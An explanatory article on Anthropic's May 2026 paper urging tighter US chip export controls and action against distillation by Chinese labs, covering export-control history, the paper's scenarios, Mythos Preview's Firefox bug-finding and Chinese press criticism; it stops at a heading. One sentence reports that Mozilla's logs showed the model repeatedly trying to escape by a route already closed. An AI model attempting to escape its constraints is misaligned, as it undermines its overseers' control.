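# Anthropic's May 2026 paper urging tougher US measures against Chinese AI

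## What was in dispute when Anthropic published its paper?

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading American developers of artificial intelligence (AI), published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", a policy paper about AI competition between the United States and China. *2028* urges the US government to tighten limits on the chips Chinese companies can obtain, act against the copying of American models through their outputs, and promote American AI abroad.

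The oldest part of the dispute was over chips. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the processors that AI developers need most, and officials, companies and scholars disagree about whether to tighten or relax those limits. Anthropic wants them tightened. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, argues that the limits shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to make its own chips sooner. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a commentary by Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sets out his case. By May 2026 the Trump administration had tried both approaches, banning one Nvidia chip in April 2025 and agreeing to license it three months later.

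### The company, the models and the chips

Anthropic makes Claude, an AI assistant that businesses, public agencies and individuals use for programming, data analysis and research. Its main American rivals are OpenAI and Google. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country and a developer of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. It also presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as, by many measures, the strongest system on sale, though a year later that model was well behind.

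A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers feed in enormous amounts of text, have the model predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to improve the next ones. Each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications. An AI chip can do thousands of them at once, and developers run thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The finished model also needs chips, because answering each user takes new calculations, a process called inference. Training also involves inference during a later stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large quantities of text and the developer rewards the better attempts.

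Compute is the industry's word for the computing power used for AI. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in AI and argues that most past gains in capability came from using more of it. Better methods matter too, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also require chips. Anthropic projected in 2025 that by 2027 training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors.

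Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the ones that most developers want, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Other American designers, including AMD, Google and Amazon, rely on much the same supply chain. Nearly all the companies in that chain are in the United States or friendly countries, which gives Washington its leverage. China's best-known alternative is Huawei, which sells AI chips under the name Ascend.

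The main Chinese developers of AI models are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI. Alibaba is an online retail and cloud computing group, and ByteDance created TikTok. The other four are younger and do little besides AI. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's weights (its trained parameters), run them on their own machines and modify them. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Anthropic objects that anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, though it adds that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

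### US chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

US export controls require a licence, which may be refused, to send listed goods and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022, under President Joe Biden. BIS explained in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that sellers now needed a licence to ship certain high-end chips to China or to supply a Chinese supercomputer. The agency cited China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its citizens as reasons for the controls.

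The package also addressed China's ability to make such chips at home. BIS placed export controls on more chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence. It told applicants to expect a refusal for Chinese-owned plants above a set level of sophistication, a policy called a presumption of denial. For logic chips, which do calculations, the cut-off was the 16- and 14-nanometre generations of manufacturing.

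Nvidia then released two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, that complied with the new limits. The 2022 rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept most of the computing power. BIS closed this loophole on October 17, 2023. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping the data-exchange test and adding a threshold for performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new threshold to cover the A800 and H800.

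The 2023 package also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, so that Chinese firms could not buy through foreign branches. It was unclear whether this covered Chinese firms that only rented chips abroad, until BIS issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes how the rule sorted countries into groups. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get no controlled chips. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, could get them without a cap, and about 120 other countries could get them up to a cap.

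Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule, and the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officers not to apply it. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, and it promised a replacement. The same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, BIS put out no new controls of the withdrawn rule's scope until the remote access rule eighteen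 months later.

The administration's policy on sales to China itself changed more than once. Nvidia had introduced the H20 chip for Chinese customers in 2024. The government banned its export in April 2025, then reversed the ban in July in exchange for 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Chinese regulators then asked Nvidia whether the H20 had security back doors and cautioned Chinese firms about buying it. Huang said that October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to virtually nothing.

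Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into its rules the next month. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) said that BIS would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case if sellers met certain security requirements. Until then, applicants had faced a presumption of denial.

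BIS drew the line by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. The basic operation in AI is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP takes the peak number of these steps per second, in trillions, doubles it because each step is two operations, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

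An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The case-by-case policy applies to chips below 21,000, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, just qualifies, while Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and does not. By the National Law Review's figures, the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which the 2022 controls had kept from China. The January 2026 rule thus allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips as powerful as those the earlier rules had blocked, though still a generation behind what American companies could buy.

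### Anthropic's earlier positions

Anthropic had argued for strict controls well before the 2028 paper. In its March 2025 submission, a response to the White House's call for ideas on an AI action plan, it asked the government to control the H20, a month before the government did so. Anthropic argued that a rule based only on raw training power would not account for the H20's strengths. The chip is weaker than the H100 at the first stage of training, but it is very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in bulk.

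The same submission made three proposals against smuggling. Countries with a high smuggling risk would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers in the middle group of countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted the government to set a lower limit because smugglers could exploit orders of that size. It also asked for more money for enforcement at BIS.

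Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*, dated April 30, 2025, recommended keeping and strengthening the Diffusion Rule's chip controls. Two weeks later, the administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. When the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic welcomed much of it, including the plans to build data centres faster, and called strict export controls a crucial next step.

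Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was blunter about the H200. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, a week after BIS announced its new policy, he told Bloomberg that shipping the chips would be a big mistake and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Amodei was criticising both the president and Nvidia, which Semafor noted is a major investor in Anthropic (*Anthropic*, 2026).

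Much of the 2028 paper's advice on chips was therefore more than a year old when the paper appeared, but Anthropic's concern about copying had shifted. In 2025 the company warned that spies or criminals might steal a model's weights. The 2028 paper concentrates on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without needing to steal any files. It also puts more emphasis on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

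### Washington and Beijing in May 2026

President Trump was in Beijing on the day the paper came out, meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping. No US president had visited China since Trump's trip in 2017. Observers had expected AI and chips to be near the top of the agenda. Huang joined the delegation at the last minute, boarding in Alaska.

American accounts of what the two leaders said about chips differ slightly. Hunnicutt (2026) reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." Trump, asked about Nvidia's chips, said that the matter "did come up" and that something could happen on it, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Both could be true if the leaders discussed Nvidia's sales but not the export controls. CSIS inferred from Trump's comments that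 the two sides had discussed very little on technology beyond shared AI safety standards. After the summit, China announced a dialogue with the United States on AI but gave no date, and Washington had issued no similar statement when Williams and Badgi wrote.

Sales of the H200 had stalled when Anthropic warned in May against loosening the controls. The US government had already loosened them and cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none, Hunnicutt reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in April that Beijing was not letting its companies buy the chips, and Trump said much the same on the flight home, adding that China wanted to develop its own. That explanation comes from the American side, but it fits how Beijing had acted earlier over the H20.

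Congress was debating chip bills at the time, including the MATCH Act. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* described lawmakers and the executive branch as split over chip policy. There was less disagreement about distillation. Anthropic noted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against it.

Anthropic was also suing the government over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision in March to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth did so after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. An appeals court in Washington heard the case on May 19 (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026) and sided with the government in September, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.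 A month before that decision, a California judge had struck down a separate designation under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

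## What does the paper argue, and what does it ask Washington to do?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a shorter version of the argument in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. China and the United States would both have such AI if China could get millions of advanced chips, in what he called a bipolar world. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while.

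The 2028 paper keeps the two futures and the emphasis on chips. It adds competition for customers abroad and distillation, on which Amodei had declined to take a position in 2025. Its scenarios are now set in 2028, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked why the date had moved in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI that arrives in 2027 would still exist in 2028, but Anthropic does not discuss the change.

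### The argument in five steps

Anthropic does not number its premises. Put in order and in their strongest form, they run as follows.

1. AI that can transform economies and armies will probably exist by 2028. Anthropic's shorthand for it is a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defined this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic expects it soon because models improve predictably as developers add compute and data, and because AI increasingly helps to build the next model.

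2. The governments under which developers build the most advanced AI will shape its rules, including whose security it protects and whose interests it serves. Autocrats have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, which limited how far they could go, and powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs chasing the frontier.

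3. Compute is the input that China lacks. It has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but these count for little without enough chips, and companies in democracies design and make nearly all the best ones. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' product plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

4. Chinese labs stay close anyway by two workarounds. They get American chips by smuggling them or by using them in foreign data centres, and they get at American models by distilling them through fraudulent accounts and by using them as research tools.

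5. If Washington and its allies close both workarounds, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

The paper's argument depends mostly on its claim about workarounds. If chips matter as much as Anthropic believes, and China has so few, Chinese models should be far behind, yet Anthropic itself says they trail by months. It attributes the discrepancy to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, which Washington could act against to widen the gap. If Chinese labs were close mainly because of their own engineering, closing the workarounds would gain the United States much less.

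Anthropic anticipates this objection and argues that Chinese labs cannot simply make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, because finding those methods also takes chips. It expects the advantage of having more compute to grow as models take over more of the research, because the lab with the most compute will also have the best AI models doing research for its next model.

A second reason for wanting a lead is safety. Anthropic worries that closely matched labs would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a comfortable lead could be more cautious.

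### Four fronts and no finish line

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models. Domestic adoption is about how well a country uses AI in its own businesses and public bodies, and global distribution is about whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. Resilience means staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, named three "races" in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*: to the frontier, for diffusion around the world, and for adoption. Anthropic has since added resilience, but says little about it beyond calling it important.

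Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the capabilities of the best models to change the balance between countries more than anything else will. It also expects them to drive adoption and distribution, since customers want the better product. But it thinks China could come out ahead even with slightly weaker models, by spreading them faster through its economy and security services and selling them cheaply abroad with state subsidies. Anthropic takes Beijing's AI+ Initiative, a government push to build AI into the economy and the state, as a sign that Chinese leaders see this too.

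Anthropic objects to calling the contest a race because a race ends with a winner, and it expects a continuing struggle for advantage instead. This fits a little oddly with the rest of the paper, which describes a "race for compute", a limited window for action and 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity". If nobody ever wins for good, it is unclear why the next two years should matter so much.

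Anthropic thinks an early lead in AI would make later leads easier to hold. It reasons that better AI makes the United States a more attractive partner, so more countries buy American systems and join the coalition that sets the rules. The best scientists keep moving to where the frontier is, and more compute produces better algorithms. In 2025 Amodei had been more tentative, writing that it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last and that a temporary lead might become a durable one.

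### Why Mythos Preview made the matter urgent

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic presents the model as a wake-up call and gives the web browser Firefox as its main example. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025.

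Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* supports those figures. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April, against 20 to 30 in each month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in a single release, and outsiders reported 41 more. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, split roughly evenly between Mythos Preview, other models and methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of odd inputs until something breaks. In total, Mythos Preview found about 310 of the 423 bugs, or nearly three-quarters.

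Mozilla's engineers deserve some of the credit. They had built a system in which a model writes and runs a test for each bug it suspects, to filter out false alarms, and they had already found many serious flaws this way with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model that can autonomously find vulnerabilities and link them into attacks, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have directed it against critical American infrastructure.

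Firefox is only partial evidence for that. Mozilla says one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker has to combine several to get through its layers of protection. Mozilla does not generally build working attacks to test whether a bug is exploitable. Its logs also showed that the model repeatedly tried and failed to escape by a route Mozilla had closed earlier.

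The result is better evidence of how quickly such a model can find flaws. Monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March before jumping to 423, so whoever has such a model a few months early can find hundreds of flaws, and repair or exploit them, before a rival has the same tool. That supports Anthropic's argument that a lead of a few months matters. It also suggests that such a lead already helps defenders a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's darker scenario, in which democracies have that lead but gain no security advantage from it.

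Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to a side still sharpening swords while its opponent had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Clark (2026), in *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos*, posted a Claude translation of the analyst's article on an email list. The analyst was reacting to Anthropic's own safety report on Mythos, so the remark is evidence of alarm in China but not independent evidence of what the model can do.

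Amodei went further in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Mythos Preview proved beyond doubt that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence", and that a country of geniuses was likely if the scaling trends held for only another year or two.

### The two scenarios

Anthropic uses two scenarios, which it calls hypothetical, to illustrate how decisions made in 2026 could play out. In the favourable one, Washington tightens the controls and the United States has a commanding lead by 2028. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls further, and China reaches near-parity.

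| | Commanding American lead | Near-parity |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. China matches the breakthroughs of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. | Chinese models trail by only a few months. |
| Chips | China's chipmakers remain years behind. Well-funded enforcement increasingly frustrates smugglers and Chinese users of foreign data centres. | China still makes few good chips, but its labs get American ones through licences, smuggling and data centres abroad. |
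| Cyber power | Defenders in democracies use AI to close off weak points, and America's advantage deters aggression. | Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. |
| Markets | American AI is the backbone of the world economy. Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies. | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread worldwide, above all in poorer countries, running models that are cheap and good enough. |
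| Rule-setting | Democracies write the rules, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. | Authoritarian governments shape the rules, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on its systems. |

The capability gap in the near-parity scenario is much like the one in May 2026. Anthropic said then that America led by "at least several months", and the scenario has Chinese models "only a few months behind". Most of the harm in the scenario therefore comes from how China uses its models: it adopts them faster at home, equips its hackers with them and sells them abroad. The paper's introduction is starker, with Chinese companies "even overtaking America", an outcome the full scenario never describes.

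On markets, the paper argues that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies would help Huawei win customers in other countries. China makes too few chips to supply both itself and foreign customers, so American chips inside China would free Huawei's chips for export. This argument is an indirect reply to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

### The three requests

Anthropic's longest request concerns chips. It asks the government to block chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to controlled chips in foreign data centres, fill gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and increase enforcement budgets. Elsewhere in the paper, it identifies the equipment gaps as the sale, servicing and maintenance of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before ASML's most advanced.

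On foreign data centres, Anthropic points to a bill that the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but the Senate had not passed. Anthropic also expects a chip shortage to hamper distillation, since a lab needs a certain amount of compute to use the data it collects.

Anthropic wants Congress and the administration to punish Chinese labs that carry out distillation attacks, its term for large-scale copying without permission, and to discourage others from doing so. It suggests a law making clear that these attacks are illegal. It also asks the government to make it easier for American labs to detect and block them, and to help the labs share technical information and intelligence about threats with one another and with officials.

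Finally, Anthropic asks the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI hardware and models abroad. It argues that Chinese suppliers will have a harder time winning over countries later if those countries build on American systems now. Anthropic proposes no new measures here, such as loans or subsidies for foreign buyers, and mostly endorses what the administration was already doing.

In the paper's summary, Anthropic names three things policymakers should do, and the third is to "accelerate democracies' adoption of AI". In its later list of requests, the third item is exports instead, and nothing in the list would help American hospitals, firms or government offices use AI sooner. This gap is surprising because Anthropic warns in the same paper that China could win through faster adoption. On its general policy page, Anthropic does say that democratic governments must greatly broaden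 their use of AI, and cites its own supply of Claude to all three branches of the US government as an example.

The requests also include nothing on talks with Beijing, although Anthropic says it supports such talks. The company says it deeply respects the Chinese people and the achievements of China's AI researchers, and hopes for peaceful relations. It says its concern is with any powerful authoritarian government that has frontier AI. In 2025 Amodei similarly wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

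Anthropic favours dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible" and thinks it will go best while the United States is far ahead. The paper contains no plan for dialogue in the meantime. Ding welcomed the support for dialogue in ChinAI but objected that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, a drawback that Anthropic does not acknowledge.

### What the paper leaves out

Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the 12-to-24-month lead. Its statement that China would match the models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030 restates that figure as dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a later estimate, by the think tank IFP, that does include a derivation. IFP starts from the top American labs' roughly 16-fold advantage in compute over their Chinese counterparts. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it expects that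 advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one researchers observe.

On those numbers, ending distillation would bring the lead to the bottom of Anthropic's range. The top, 24 months, is much harder to reach. A sixteen-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, a 24-month lead would take an advantage of about 170-fold. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector after tightening the controls, which would give a lead of about 11 months. The comparison is rough, because IFP compares leading labs and the cited study compares countries. Anthropic could also reply that past rates understate the effect, since it expects AI to speed up AI development.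 But it doesn't calculate how much larger the effect would be, and the upper half of its range depends on that calculation.

It is also unclear how long a lead the United States needs. Anthropic says that one to two years would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but does not estimate how long setting them would take.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Amodei said in September 2026 that the lead should be "as large as possible".

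Anthropic also does not estimate how much its three requests would reduce American chipmakers' sales, how much more money enforcement would need, or how Beijing might retaliate. By September, officials were thinking about possible Chinese retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says the administration wanted to hold China back without losing access to Chinese rare earths, which are used in precision-guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution added that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A government could accept Anthropic's whole argument and still decide that the drawbacks of some measures outweigh the benefits.

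The paper is vaguer on enforcement than Anthropic's March 2025 submission, which made specific proposals against smuggling. The 2028 paper asks for larger budgets but names no sum. It does not explain how officials would find out who is using a rented chip in a country such as Malaysia, or what penalty would deter a Chinese lab with no business in the United States.

Ding's complaint in ChinAI that Anthropic allows for only two futures is fair, because each scenario changes several things at once. In one, the controls work, American models extend their lead, customers buy American and democracies write the rules. In the other, all of this goes wrong. But Washington could close the loopholes and American models might still lead by only eight or nine months, or they could stay well ahead while cheaper Chinese models won most customers in poorer countries. The paper offers policymakers little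 guidance on such mixed outcomes, even though its four fronts imply that a country can lead on one and trail on another.

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that companies in democracies should jointly slow down while preserving the American lead. Neither scenario in the 2028 paper includes such a slowdown. The paper treated the lead as something to extend and did not consider that the United States might want to give up part of it.

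## Is the advice self-interested, as China's Science and Technology Daily says?

Anthropic would profit from much of what it asks Washington to do, as Science and Technology Daily quickly pointed out. The newspaper's articles are not government statements, but it is the official newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which promotes Chinese technology.

The first response, three sentences long, came on May 20. Tang and Hu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* that Anthropic's talk of a 12-to-24-month American lead was essentially about protecting its own business, and that real high-tech companies despise the suppression of foreign peers, whatever the motive. They gave no evidence for either claim. Hu Dingkun then wrote a fuller version with Liang Yilian, which the newspaper printed on May 30 and put online on June 1.

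### The case against Anthropic

Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, begin by calling the date of Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed". They don't say why, but Trump was in Beijing that day. They complain that Anthropic urged tougher measures when it could have called for dialogue. They also object that Anthropic, as a technology company and not an international affairs think tank, has no business advising the government on how to contain China. As a sign that this had been building, they cite job advertisements from March and April 2026 for geopolitical analysts, one paying up to $295,000 a year.

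Liang and Hu consider the paper closer to lobbying than to research. They say Anthropic had at least three aims: to look superior by portraying Chinese labs as dependent on American chips and on distilling American models, to get the government to weaken its competitors, and to get help selling abroad. They attribute this to anxiety about price. Anthropic has spent heavily on compute and charges a lot to recover the money, while Chinese models are improving and cost far less. They suggest that Anthropic cut its prices instead of publishing "policy manifestos".

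The complaint about dialogue is partly right. Anthropic doesn't ask Washington to hold talks with Beijing, but Liang and Hu leave out that Anthropic supports such talks.

The complaint that Anthropic strayed outside its field is weaker, because American officials had sought the company's views. Its March 2025 submission responded to a White House request, and in December 2025 its national security policy head, Tarun Chhabra, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Chhabra (2025) made much the same case as the May 2026 paper and accused Chinese labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American investment.

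An AI developer also knows things that a think tank does not, such as what it takes to train a model and how customers use it. But the developer has no such advantage in predicting what the Chinese armed forces would do with AI or which suppliers poorer countries would choose, and much of the paper is about those questions.

### The job advertisements

Liang and Hu describe the best-paid job accurately. Anthropic offered a *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* $265,000 to $295,000 a year to follow "the full stack of AI competition", from chips and energy to investment and government policy, and to brief officials and congressional staff. It wanted at least seven years' experience and the ability to do research in Mandarin.

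The advertisement supports their view that Anthropic's analysis is not neutral. The company asked for rigorous, independent work, but described the team's purpose as helping the United States and other democracies come through the arrival of powerful AI. An analyst there could presumably report that Chinese labs were closer to American labs than colleagues thought, but would find it harder to conclude that an American lead was a bad goal.

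The job advertisement is weaker evidence of a commercial motive. The analyst would inform internal strategy and work with the commercial team, among others, but a team with that purpose would want such an analyst even if the company earned nothing from its advice.

Liang and Hu mention several such jobs and may have included Anthropic's *Geopolitical Intelligence Analyst*, a post in the security team that had little to do with lobbying. Anthropic described the work as identifying threats from foreign states to its own people and operations. The hiring can't explain the company's position in any case, since Amodei had called for strict chip controls in January 2025, more than a year earlier.

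### Are Anthropic's prices so much higher?

AI companies charge software developers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends. Liang and Hu cite a comparison of 11 models by Morph, which they call an American benchmarking company. By their account, generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models costs two to three times more than with comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times more than with DeepSeek's.

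They give no title or date for the comparison, but Morph published similar ratios in March 2026. Morph's *Claude API vs ChatGPT API Pricing (March 2026)* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.9 times the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for input and 1.8 times for output. Morph's *LLM Cost Calculator* (2026) lists a million output tokens at $25 for Opus 4.6 and $0.38 for DeepSeek V3.2, a ratio of about 66.

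The 50 million figure may come from another Morph page, which Wombatech's *What Is an LLM API* (2026) preserves as it stood on June 9. A table on that page estimated what a programming tool would cost if it read 50 million tokens a day and wrote 5 million. If Liang and Hu used an earlier version of that table, they mistook text the model reads for text it generates.

Morph has a commercial interest too. It sells programming tools and access to Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, so it gains when customers notice how cheap those models are. Its figures are still usable because they are the developers' public list prices. Morph also acknowledged in March that Claude could be cheaper for some jobs. Anthropic discounted text that a customer sends repeatedly by 90 percent, compared with roughly 50 percent at OpenAI. In one of Morph's examples, a chatbot with a long set of fixed instructions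 cost about $4.50 with Claude and $12.50 with OpenAI.

The comparison with OpenAI was out of date within days of the article, if not before. On June 9, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million tokens of output and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. The programming tool would have cost $375 a day to run with Opus 4.8 and $400 with GPT-5.5, though it would have cost $750 with Anthropic's new top model, Claude Fable 5. The comparison with DeepSeek held up well, since its V4 Flash would have handled the same volume for $8.40.

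The comparison had changed again by November. The table shows the cost of 50 million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as the starting point for most work, costs $20 per million output tokens, or $1,000 in total. Morph (2026) collected the prices on November 10, except for that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later that month. That price comes from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

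| Model | Developer | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $40.00 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $40.00 | $2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $20.00 | $1,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $10.00 | $500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $10.00 | $500 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | $6.00 | $300 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | $4.40 | $220 |
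| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | DeepSeek | $3.96 | $198 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | DeepSeek | $1.20 | $60 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | $1.20 | $60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.50 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.50 | $25 |

Anthropic and OpenAI now charge the same for their best models. Chinese models are cheaper, by widely varying amounts. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, nine times as much as GLM-5.3 and 33 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek rates above its older V4 Pro. DeepSeek also halves its prices outside peak hours.

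Among cheap models, Anthropic now undercuts DeepSeek for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for longer ones. In June, Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku 4.5, cost $5 per million output tokens. Anthropic has therefore done roughly what Liang and Hu recommended, though OpenAI was also cutting its prices, and it is hard to say how much Chinese competition influenced Anthropic's decision.

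List prices are a rough guide to what customers spend. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token, since a more expensive model may need fewer tokens to solve the same problem. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), written for investors, adds that repeated steps and failed attempts account for most of the bill. But Anthropic's models since Opus 4.7 divide the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than its earlier ones did, so customers pay more than the list price suggests.

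Liang and Hu are right that Anthropic's leading models are expensive and that some capable Chinese ones are far cheaper. It is less clear whether this makes the company anxious. In the paper, Anthropic worries about cheap Chinese AI mainly because of the influence it would give Beijing abroad. It also says that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones.

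Analysts at PitchBook took a similar view in June. They credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 54 percent of the enterprise coding market and annual revenue of about $2.5 billion. They thought open-weight models were catching up on benchmarks but did not fit into companies' existing systems as well as Claude Code did.

### What Anthropic stands to gain and lose

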